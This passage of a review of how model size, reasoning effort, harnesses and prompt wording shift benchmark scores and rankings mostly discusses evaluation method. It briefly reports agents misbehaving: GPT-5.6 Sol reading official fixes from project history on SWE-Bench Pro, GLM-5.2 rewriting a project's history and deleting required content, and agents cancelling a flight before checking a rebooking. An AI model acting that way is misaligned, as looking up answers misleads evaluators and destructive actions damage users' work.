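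| Qwen3 model | Reasoning on | Change when switched off | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 64% | −9 points | about 55% |
| 14 billion | 84% | −12 points | about 72% |
| 32 billion | 72% | +12 points | about 84% |

The 14-billion-parameter model beats the 32-billion one by 12 points with reasoning on, but trails it by about the same margin with reasoning off. Karmakar and Chatterjee infer from the transcripts that the 14-billion model needs reasoning to work out the chain, while the 32-billion model can manage without it. When the larger model does reason, they suggest, it uses up its output allowance and then tends to give up early. They did not test this explanation. Scores in the other tool-using tiers hardly changed, so the reversal depends on five tasks.

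### Office tasks and open-ended analysis

Another reversal appears in the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), which tests routine office work such as searching text files, analyzing spreadsheets and querying databases. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes the test's 19 question templates. Software filled each template 30 times with different values and data so that models could not have memorized the answers. Most models went through the full set eight times, or 4,560 attempts each.

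The Qwen2.5 models scored 41.6% at 7 billion parameters, 66.6% at 14 billion, 55.9% at 32 billion and 71.1% at 72 billion. The 14-billion model beat the 32-billion one by almost 11 points, and each score's 95% interval extends only about one point in either direction, so chance variation between runs did not cause the reversal.

The choice of templates could still explain the smaller Qwen2.5 model's lead. Each template is worth about 5 points, and models often solve nearly all versions of one and none of another. For example, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and reasoning off found the requested fact in every version of one database question but failed all but one of the spreadsheet questions in eight full runs. Two templates that happened to suit the smaller Qwen2.5 model could account for its whole lead. It did better on these 19 kinds of question, but a different set of office tasks might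 reverse the ranking.

The published scores do not support Roig's further claim that the 14-billion-parameter model beats the 32-billion one in the Qwen3 generation too. On the same hardware with reasoning off, the larger model scored 61.6% and the smaller 58.7%. With reasoning on, the smaller model scored 69.1% and the larger 67.6%, but the intervals overlap.

KAMI also includes a clear case where the harness made a strong model fail. One template asks for the words at two random positions in a text file. The July 2025 version of Qwen3 235B had the best overall KAMI score, about 88%, but scored only 57.9% on this template, while Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model from Meta, scored 80.0%.

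The usual solution is to write a short program that finds the words. If the program printed nothing, the harness reported that the code had run successfully "with no output". The Qwen3 model sometimes treated this as a sign that the tool was broken and tried to count the words itself, which never worked. It used the programming tool in 59% of its attempts, and 97.9% of those succeeded. The product of these two rates is almost exactly its score on the template, so nearly all of its failures came from attempts without the tool. A clearer message would therefore probably have helped more than a larger model.

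Small changes to a task could also shrink the gap between large and small models. On one database question, models often guessed how the data was organized. Roig told them to look up the structure first and gave one column a clearer name. The average score rose from 19.6 to 29.3 out of 30, and the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning off rose from 1 to 26. But similar hints on a harder question lowered the large Qwen3 model's score, from 71.7% to 56.2% in one set of runs. With the hints, it more often capitalized values that the database stored in lower case, and it stopped sampling the data to check.

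In KAMI and AgentFloor, the user sets the goal. In *Hunt Instead of Wait*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models a database and two tools but no question. The models had to decide what to investigate and when to stop, then report what they found. The databases contained hospital records, data from wearable sensors and company accounts. Another model compared the reports with a checklist of 2,058 facts that the data could support. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 47.7%.

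Within the Qwen2.5 family, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by less than 3%, and in several settings a smaller model did better than a larger one. Newer Qwen models explored for more rounds on two of the three databases and scored higher on the third, although they used only 3 or 4 billion parameters per token. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that training for agentic work matters more than size, since Qwen2.5 had no such training.

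The first result is better evidence than the second. A new generation brings many changes besides agentic training, and one of the newer models, Qwen3-Next, has 80 billion parameters in total, though it uses few of them at a time. The Qwen2.5 comparison shows that size may help very little on a task the models weren't trained for, but it doesn't show that smaller models do better.

### Evidence that larger siblings do better

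To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to give several siblings the same agentic training. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came close with AgentFounder, a set of models that Alibaba built for web research. Between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, they added a stage that trained the models on synthetic examples of planning, choosing tools and making multi-step decisions. They compared three model sizes on research tasks.

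| Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.4% |
| 4 billion | 32.7% |
| 30 billion | 48.9% |

Scores rise by about 6 points for each doubling of total parameters over the whole range. The 30-billion model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, fewer than the 4-billion model does if that model uses all of its parameters. In this case, total parameters seem to predict performance better than parameters used per token.

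Training also mattered. The 30-billion-parameter AgentFounder beat two much larger general models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (43.0%) and Kimi K2 (29.6%). This result and the Qwen2.5 finding come from studies that used different tasks, and neither study compared several sizes both with and without agentic training, so together they do not establish that size helps on agentic tasks only after such training.

The broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six agentic benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis and software engineering. The models had the same prompts and tools, and each worked alone and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. Performance rose roughly linearly with a model's score on a general capability index (p = 0.008).

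That index measures knowledge, reasoning and programming, not size. Only five of the nine models, three versions of GPT-5 and two of Gemini 2.5, have a sibling of another size in the study. In both groups the model sold as larger has the higher index, so the general trend favors larger siblings. But the index had a correlation of only 0.45 with the models' average scores when working alone, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in those scores. On two of the benchmarks each combination attempted just 20 tasks, so individual rankings there are unreliable.

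The effect of model size is harder to judge when models work in teams. Kim and colleagues found that, relative to a single model, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher on financial analysis, while a team whose members could not communicate scored 70% lower on a planning game. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* reports that teams of small models consistently beat much larger single models on research tasks that require many tools. This comparison changes both the harness and the model size, so it cannot show that a small model is better than a large one. The same study found that results depended mainly on the capacity of the model directing the team, which suggests that size still helps in that role.

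Performance on agentic tasks has improved most clearly over time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model then had a horizon of about an hour, and later models have gone well beyond that. These figures compare successive generations, and developers rarely disclose model sizes, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from size.

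### Completing a task and knowing when not to

Most agentic tests give credit only for completing the task, but sometimes an agent should stop. In one example from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Several models canceled the flight before finding that the rebooking was impossible.

The researchers built 263 pairs of tasks to measure both skills. One task in each pair is an ordinary request. The other changes a single detail, such as by removing a tool or making two instructions conflict, so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. A model earns credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

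| Model | Did what it should | Held back when it should | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

The smaller Gemini model scores slightly higher than the larger one on the first column alone, but the larger model leads by 22 points on the second. The two models come from neighboring releases, so some of the difference may be due to newer training.

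Anthropic's models also score higher as they go up in price and capability. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 49.7% of pairs right, Sonnet 4.6 got 53.4% and Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Each model attempted each task once. The researchers report a 95% interval of about ±6 points for the difference between Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the uncertainty is similar here, Opus is probably better than Haiku, but the gap between Haiku and Sonnet could be chance. The models' version numbers also differ, so the effect of size again can't be separated from that of generation.

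Liu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone will not solve the problem, because completing tasks and holding back are largely separate skills. Their best evidence is that a model that completes one version of a pair is no more likely to handle the other, with an average correlation of −0.10 between the two. This supports the claim that the skills are separate, but it is weaker evidence about size, which the study did not vary independently. In both families above, the model sold as larger was better at holding back.

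### Possible causes of the reversals

Long tasks magnify small differences between models because the chances of getting each step right multiply, just as they do across the tokens of a long answer scored by exact match. A larger sibling that makes some trivial error slightly more often, such as leaving out a required field, could score much lower than the smaller one on a long task.

This assumes that a failed step ends the job. In practice an agent can try again, but *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026), which covers six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, found that small models are prone to repeating the call that just failed. Harnesses normally keep the failed call and its error message in the transcript. With a fixed set of four possible actions, recording the failure raised the probability of the failed action from 0.06 to 0.54.

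To find the reason, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that did not mention failure. Most of the effect remained, with 83% attributable to the presence of the call's text. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. The repeated text also had less influence on larger models, at least over this small range of sizes, so this kind of compounding should favor larger siblings.

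Compounding errors also cannot be the initial cause of the 14-billion-parameter Ministral's failures. It succeeded on only 24% of tasks that needed a single tool call, where errors had little chance to accumulate.

Compression for serving is another possible explanation. KAMI compared five models with versions compressed to eight bits per parameter. Overall scores differed by at most 3 points, and four of the five compressed versions did slightly better. Scores on a single task can differ more. On the template about words in a text file, the compressed version of the large Qwen3 scored 40.0% against 57.9% for the original, mostly because it used the programming tool less often. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran their open models through Ollama, a program for running models locally, whose standard downloads often use fewer than eight bits. KAMI's results do not show how compression that heavy affects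 scores.

Differences in post-training could produce a reversal at any size. In *AgentAbstain*, the share of pairs that OpenAI's models got right fell from 49.6% for GPT-5 to 40.6% for GPT-5.1, then rose through 42.9% and 48.7% to 52.5% for GPT-5.5. A developer can evidently make a newer model worse at one kind of agentic task while improving it elsewhere, and the same could happen to one sibling in a family. This would fit the Qwen2.5 result on KAMI, because a dip caused by size itself would be expected to recur in the next generation, and the dip at 32 billion parameters did not clearly do so.

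For the Ministral models, the chat template is the most suspicious element. It marks where each message and tool call begins and ends for the model. Templates vary between model families, and a mismatch can garble the conversation or cause the harness to miss a tool call. AgentFloor's harness accepts a call only if it arrives in the field that the serving software reserves for tool calls, so a call written as ordinary text does not count.

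Karmakar and Chatterjee suspect a mismatch of this kind in Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model that scored 93% on single tool calls and 16% on chains of two. They don't suggest this for the 14-billion Ministral or examine how Mistral trained the three siblings. Missed tool calls can't explain all of the 14-billion model's shortfall, because it also scored 26 points lower than its 8-billion sibling on tasks without tools. A faulty template, a badly compressed copy or poorer post-training could affect both kinds of task. Rerunning the same model at full precision on different serving software would help to distinguish a setup problem from a weakness in the model.

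## When the same model is told to reason more

Models in the same family differ in training as well as size, so a gap between their scores could have several causes. Raising one model's reasoning effort leaves its weights unchanged, and a tester can also keep the prompt, harness and metric fixed. If the score then falls, the cause can't be that the model knows less or had worse training.

The comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because developers often train a model to behave differently at each setting, which may change its other habits too. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the methods. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow an effort keyword in its system prompt, and Moonshot penalized Kimi K3 in training for exceeding a token budget.

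More reasoning may not increase the total computation. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, the model averaged 21.5 steps with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much because the model reread the growing transcript at every step.

### Thirty-six comparisons on agentic tasks

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agentic benchmarks in 21,730 runs. The tasks included programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The paper compared low with high reasoning effort for OpenAI's o4-mini, and no reasoning with high effort for three Claude models. Higher effort brought no gain in 21 of 36 comparisons.

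In their abstract, Kapoor and colleagues make the stronger claim that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. They do not list the 36 pairs, but a selection from their published scores that reproduces the total of 21 contains 17 falls in accuracy and 4 ties.

| Model | Fell | Tied | Rose | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | −2.4 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.8 points |
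| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 points |
| o4-mini | 4 | 2 | 6 | +4.1 points |
| All | 17 | 4 | 15 | +0.4 points |

If reasoning effort made no difference and each of the 32 untied comparisons were a coin toss, scores would fall in 17 or more of them about 43% of the time. The counts are therefore no evidence that more effort generally lowers scores, but they do show that it often produced no measurable improvement.

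Most of these scores come from a single run, and several of the tests have 50 tasks or fewer. The largest fall was on a test of airline customer service, where Claude Opus 4.1 went from 54% to 32%. That is 11 tasks out of 50, or about 2.3 standard errors, and one chance difference of that size among 36 comparisons would not be surprising. The largest rise was on 307 competitive programming problems, where o4-mini went from 31% to 58%. That change is about seven standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

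The direction of the effect could also depend on the harness. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code. Higher reasoning effort lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 11 points in the harness built for that benchmark and raised it by 7 points in a general-purpose one. With only 45 tasks, both changes could be due to chance, but a tester who used only one harness would have reported a loss or a gain depending on which one they chose.

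"High" was also a modest setting for the Claude models, with a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens. OpenAI does not publish o4-mini's equivalent figure, so the rows of the table do not represent equal increases in effort.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that the prompt could keep a model's score from reflecting what it had achieved. Agents on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, are instructed not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the information it needed but withheld the answer because it was not sure the information was sufficient. It scored 7% without reasoning and 14% with it, while o4-mini, a much cheaper model, scored 28% at low reasoning effort. There was also a conflict between the benchmark's instructions, which were to leave the answer blank if the agent could not find the information, and the harness's, which were to mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models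 marked the attempt as unsuccessful and added an explanation, which the scoring program treated as a wrong answer.

### Tasks solved at low effort and failed at high effort

Sun and colleagues tested eight newer models on two question-answering tests and two agentic ones. Higher effort usually raised the overall score, but models also failed some tasks at high effort that they had solved at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, because it gained five tasks and lost eight.

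As Sun and colleagues point out, random variation between runs can produce such losses even if effort never lowers a task's chance of success. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p at the lower setting and q at the higher one. If the two runs are independent, then

chance of success at the lower setting only = p(1 − q)

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.8, the chance of success at the lower setting only is 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%, and the chance of success at the higher setting only is 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%. On 89 such tasks, the model would lose about 12 and gain about 21, even though every task had become easier for it. Sol's net loss of three tasks doesn't mean much either. If 13 tasks change outcome and each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least eight will be losses about 29% of the time.

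Repeated runs reduce this problem but don't remove it. Sun and colleagues also examined published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs per task at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if the model had solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four times at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. But a task with a 30% chance of success at both settings would meet this criterion about 18% of the time:

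(1 − 0.7^4) × 0.7^4 ≈ 0.18

Sun and colleagues say the losses occurred about as often as would be expected by chance, and they do not claim that more effort made any particular task harder.

Sun and colleagues recommend trying the lowest reasoning setting first and repeating the task at the highest only if an outside check shows that the first attempt failed. This method matched or beat a single run at the highest setting for every model and benchmark. That result was almost guaranteed, because they reconstructed the method from existing runs and counted a task as solved if either run had succeeded. On DeepSWE, they made a fairer comparison by allowing two attempts under each policy.

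| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra high | Extra high, then extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% |

Making two attempts at the highest setting succeeded most often, though it cost more. The table also shows how much effort can help on long tasks, which is unexpected given the 36 earlier comparisons. The two studies used different models, tasks and effort settings, so it is unclear which of these explains the contrast.

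### More reasoning can change the method

Some of the gain from higher reasoning effort on the second agentic test, SWE-Bench Pro, came from finding the answers. The test asks agents to fix problems in real software projects, and the project history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort, and its score rose from 61% to 77%. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59% at both settings. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash still improved by 16 and 18 points from their lowest reasoning setting to their highest, so access to the fixes does not explain every gain.

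SWE-Bench Pro counts a correct solution as a failure if it cost more than $5, and Terminal-Bench imposes time limits, so a lower score at high effort can mean that runs exceeded these limits. In other cases, the extra work itself caused the failure. GLM-5.2 passed one Terminal-Bench task at lower effort but failed it at maximum effort. In the failed run, it checked its work more often but also rewrote the project's history, deleting something that the task required it to keep.

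The effect can also differ between skills. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 240 teamwork tasks in eight categories, such as taking initiative and handling conflict. To separate teamwork from general ability, it scored each model only on the tasks the model could solve alone. When six models were switched from their lightest reasoning setting to high effort, five gained between 2.7 and 5.7 points out of 100, while Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 3.7.

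Kimi's 3.7-point loss came mostly from its score for taking initiative, which fell by 25.7 points. That drop accounts for 3.2 points of the loss, because the overall score is the average of eight categories. In these tasks, a model has to notice that a colleague needs help or that nobody has picked up a job. At high effort, Kimi wrote more but used fewer tools, so it read less of the shared workspace and missed the problem. The other models generally took more initiative at high effort, but they also gave in more easily to a pushy teammate. Claude Opus 5.5 gave in on 90% of conflict runs at its default setting and 96% at high effort.

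A score can also rise without any improvement in method. Toh, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *ScrambleToolBench*, gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so that the only way to learn what a tool did was to try it. In one version of the test, seven of the names changed places between tasks. There is a cheap way to find a tool that has moved:

1. Call its old name and see which tool responds.
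2. Look up the name that this other tool had before the change.
3. Call that name, and repeat until the missing tool responds.

The seven names move in a single cycle, so an agent that knew all the tools before the change needs at most six extra calls to follow the chain. Trying the other names at random takes about 14 on average. At higher reasoning settings, the models completed a larger share of task sequences, but they did so by searching more exhaustively, which used many more tokens, and they still didn't follow the chain. Each task allowed 100 steps, which left room for a long search. A tighter limit would probably have made the extra reasoning less useful.

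### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) provides the clearest evidence that reasoning can do harm. It presents tasks designed to expose the problem, on which accuracy fell as models reasoned for longer. Some were simple counting questions with irrelevant details. A question might describe someone who has an apple and an orange, give a probability that the apple is of a certain variety, and ask how many fruits the person has. With more reasoning, Claude models became more likely to try to use the probability. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted such distractions better, but when a question merely resembled a famous problem, they tended to apply that problem's solution.

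In another task, models predicted students' grades from information about their habits. When they reasoned longer, some models gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to weaker predictors such as sleep. Adding worked examples to the prompt largely corrected this, so here too the harm from longer reasoning depended partly on the prompt.

These failures resemble those on the distractor tasks of the Inverse Scaling Prize, and neither set shows how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Changing the reasoning effort also differs from Hakim's intervention, which changed the prompt to ask for brief answers.

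### What effort can reveal about size

Higher effort can lower a model's score even though its weights stay the same. A larger sibling's low score therefore doesn't prove that it knows less. It may have been distracted, searched in the wrong place or run into a limit, but the effort experiments can't show that any of this happened in a particular pair of siblings. Extra parameters give a model more capacity to store knowledge and more computation for every token, while extra effort mostly gives it more tokens to work with, so a model that gains nothing from more reasoning might still gain from being larger.

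Testing models from the same family at several reasoning settings gives more direct evidence. In AgentFloor, switching reasoning off reversed the ranking of two Qwen3 models. Sun and colleagues tested three models from one family, of which Sol is the most expensive and Luna the cheapest. The table gives their accuracy in percent on Terminal-Bench and on AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that each model attempted ten times.

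| Test | Model | Off | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| AIME | GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| AIME | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7 | 65.2 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
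| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |

On AIME, Luna leads Terra by 18 points with reasoning off but trails it by 14 at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, a more expensive model always beats a cheaper one at the same setting, but Luna at extra-high effort beats Terra at medium effort and Sol with reasoning off. A tester who compared those runs without reporting the settings would seem to have found a smaller model that outperforms both larger ones. Even at the same setting, the three models may use different amounts of computation, because each may reason for a different length of time.

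## How wording and format change scores and rankings

A tester can also change only the wording or layout of the prompt while keeping the model and its settings fixed. Prompt sensitivity is how much one model's score varies across prompts that ask for the same thing. The simplest measure is the spread, which is the best score minus the worst. The spread tends to grow as testers try more prompts, so some researchers report the standard deviation instead.

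In a ranking reversal, one of two models scores higher under one prompt and the other scores higher under a different prompt. Either effect can occur without the other, as these invented scores show.

| Test | Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Large | 90 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| First | Small | 80 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Second | Large | 70 | 71 | 73 | 3 |
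| Second | Small | 72 | 70 | 71 | 2 |

On the first test, both models' scores vary widely with the prompt, but the larger model always leads by 10 points. On the second, scores hardly change, but the ranking still reverses. A reversal happens when changing the prompt shifts one model's score relative to the other's by more than the gap between them, so it is most likely when the models' scores are close.

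*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measured how often four models give in under pressure. Verdicts agreed only moderately across three phrasings of the same item, but the broad ranking of the models was stable.

### Colons, synonyms and reversed rankings

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces, separators and the labels on answer options. They tested five open models and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks. In one task, the model reads a short passage and decides whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 got 4.3% right when the prompt used the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the two colons.

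That pair is extreme, and with ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. Larger models were also sensitive to format. Across 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, although the researchers used different metrics for the two models and ran LLaMA 2 in compressed form.

Changing the format also reversed the ranking of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models. When one led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. The reversal rate was the same for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and Falcon models, so a fivefold difference in size did not make the ranking more reliable.

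In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the instructions for 25 of their 39 tasks, then removed the faulty versions by hand, which left about 200 paraphrases per task. On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one paraphrase and ninth under another.

Their results also include a reversal between siblings. Flan-T5-large has 780 million parameters and Flan-T5-XL has 3 billion.

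| Instruction | Flan-T5-large | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Write a word that excludes the letter … | 54% | 19% |
| Write a word that lacks the letter … | 12% | 81% |

Mizrahi and colleagues chose this example because the differences were large. The percentages are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the test had only 26 questions, one per letter. But the same change of verb lowered the smaller model's score by 28 points and raised the larger model's by 46, on average over the instructions that contained it.

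The researchers used Kendall's W to measure how closely the paraphrases agreed on the ranking of all the models. W is 1 if every prompt gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple language tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder ones. The prompts for the harder tasks included an example of the expected answer format, which may partly explain the higher agreement.

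Most of these models were small, but tiny changes also affected OpenAI's models. When asked which of two words rhymed with a third, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, scored 8% if a comma came before the two options and 85% if a colon did. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) surveys later work in which neutral reformatting moved models by up to eight places on a leaderboard.

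### How much of the sensitivity comes from answer matching

A score of 8% on a choice between two words is odd, since guessing would give about 50%. Either the model kept choosing the wrong word or the scoring program failed to recognize many of its answers.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, and compared conventional scoring with scoring by a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For multiple-choice questions, conventional scoring takes the option to which the tested model assigns the highest probability. For open questions, it uses fixed rules to find the answer in the model's reply and compare it with the correct one. With the judge, the tested model writes a reply, and Gemini checks whether it matches the correct answer.

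The table shows results for the four open models in the study. The rank correlation is 1 if two prompts put the models in the same order, and the figures are averages over all pairs of prompts.

| Measure | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge | 28 points | 0.5 points |
| Rank correlation on ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
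| Rank correlation on OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Rank correlation on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Under conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. Stable rankings don't always require a judge, however. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues scored answers with a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, and the rankings were as stable as with the judge.

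In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model math word problems from GSM8K, with one solved example in the prompt. The model scored 3.0% when a program looked for the dataset's own answer marker, and 86.9% when the researchers instead asked it to state its final answer as a number.

These results show that a rigid metric can produce enormous sensitivity, much as exact match can make gradual improvement look like a jump, but not that little sensitivity remains without one. On multiple-choice tests, Hua and colleagues changed more than the strictness of the matching, because the conventional method compares the probabilities of the answer options, while the judge reads a written reply. The experiment is therefore good evidence against scoring by option probabilities, but it does not show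 that a program had missed correct written answers. Sclar and colleagues' example with the colons also used option probabilities, so no program misread a reply there, but the objection to that scoring method still applies.

Even with the judge, the prompt still considerably affected the order of the four open models on GPQA Diamond, where the correlation was 0.50. The correlation rose to 0.90 when three commercial models were included, probably because they beat the open ones under nearly every prompt.

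Individual answers changed even where scores did not. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions got the same verdict every time, compared with 73% across all six benchmarks. Gains on some questions largely cancel losses on others in the average score. If a model's answers to 48 of 100 questions were coin tosses, its total score would have a standard deviation of only about 3.5 points. This variation therefore matters much less for comparing models on a large test than for getting the answer to a single question.

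Pushkin and colleagues also found a drop in scores that better answer extraction did not remove. Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, scored 83.8% when the prompt contained only the problem. With human-written examples added, it scored at most 74.2%, even when the researchers asked for its final answer separately. The examples apparently made it worse at solving the problems.

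### Sensitivity in newer and larger models

Recent models' scores are fairly steady on standard question-answering tests when the metric is tolerant. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Hua and colleagues found standard deviations of about 1 point or less on ARC-Challenge for all seven models, which date from 2024 and 2025. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, they report 1.8 points with a judge and 14.1 with conventional scoring. Most of the apparent gain in steadiness since 2023 would therefore disappear if everyone had used a judge from the start. Some of the rest may reflect higher scores, since a model that gets 96% right has few uncertain answers left to change.

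Layout can still change scores a lot on a single test. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) compared two layouts of the same instruction on six models and seven benchmarks: the standard prompt of HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, and the template of another tool, DSPy. No model's average score changed by more than 2.3 points. But on GPQA, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters rose from 40.4% to 55.8% with the DSPy template, while GPT-4o fell from 45.5% to 41.7%, which reversed their order. Some of the HELM scores came from the public leaderboard, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

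The evidence on size itself is mixed. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that larger ones were less sensitive. The study split a model's preference for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question, then measured how much these contributions changed with the template. It did not measure accuracy. Most of the important contributions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same, so a low value on this measure does not guarantee a steady score.

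Two other sources report the opposite trend. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), earlier researchers found that the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly within the Llama-2-chat family, from 0.133 at 7 billion parameters to 0.156 at 70 billion, although the average score also improved. The largest model scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that, among models that score a recorded sequence of actions against an instruction, larger models within each family tended to be more sensitive to paraphrases of the instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive.

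Training may affect a model's sensitivity to prompt wording as much as size does. In *SyPS* (2026), which measures sensitivity to social cues in the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter model was the steadiest, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely from one another. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to reason about mathematics changed only modestly in accuracy across five versions of its system prompt.

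There is less evidence about agentic work. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested whether small models are reliable enough for particular jobs in an agent harness, using four phrasings of each prompt. According to the paper, a result from one phrasing is too fragile to rely on in borderline cases.

### Chain-of-thought prompting and model size

Some prompts change what the model does as well as how the question is worded. The clearest case is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared a prompt containing eight solved problems with their reasoning to one whose solved problems gave only the answers. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

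| Family | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The reasoning examples helped the large models and slightly hurt the small ones, which wrote fluent but illogical steps. They also widened the largest PaLM's lead over the 62-billion-parameter version from 8 points to 27. If only the smaller of these two models had been given the examples, it would have scored 12 points higher than the larger one. The GPT-3 comparison isolates the effect of size less well, because the largest model was also a newer version than the others.

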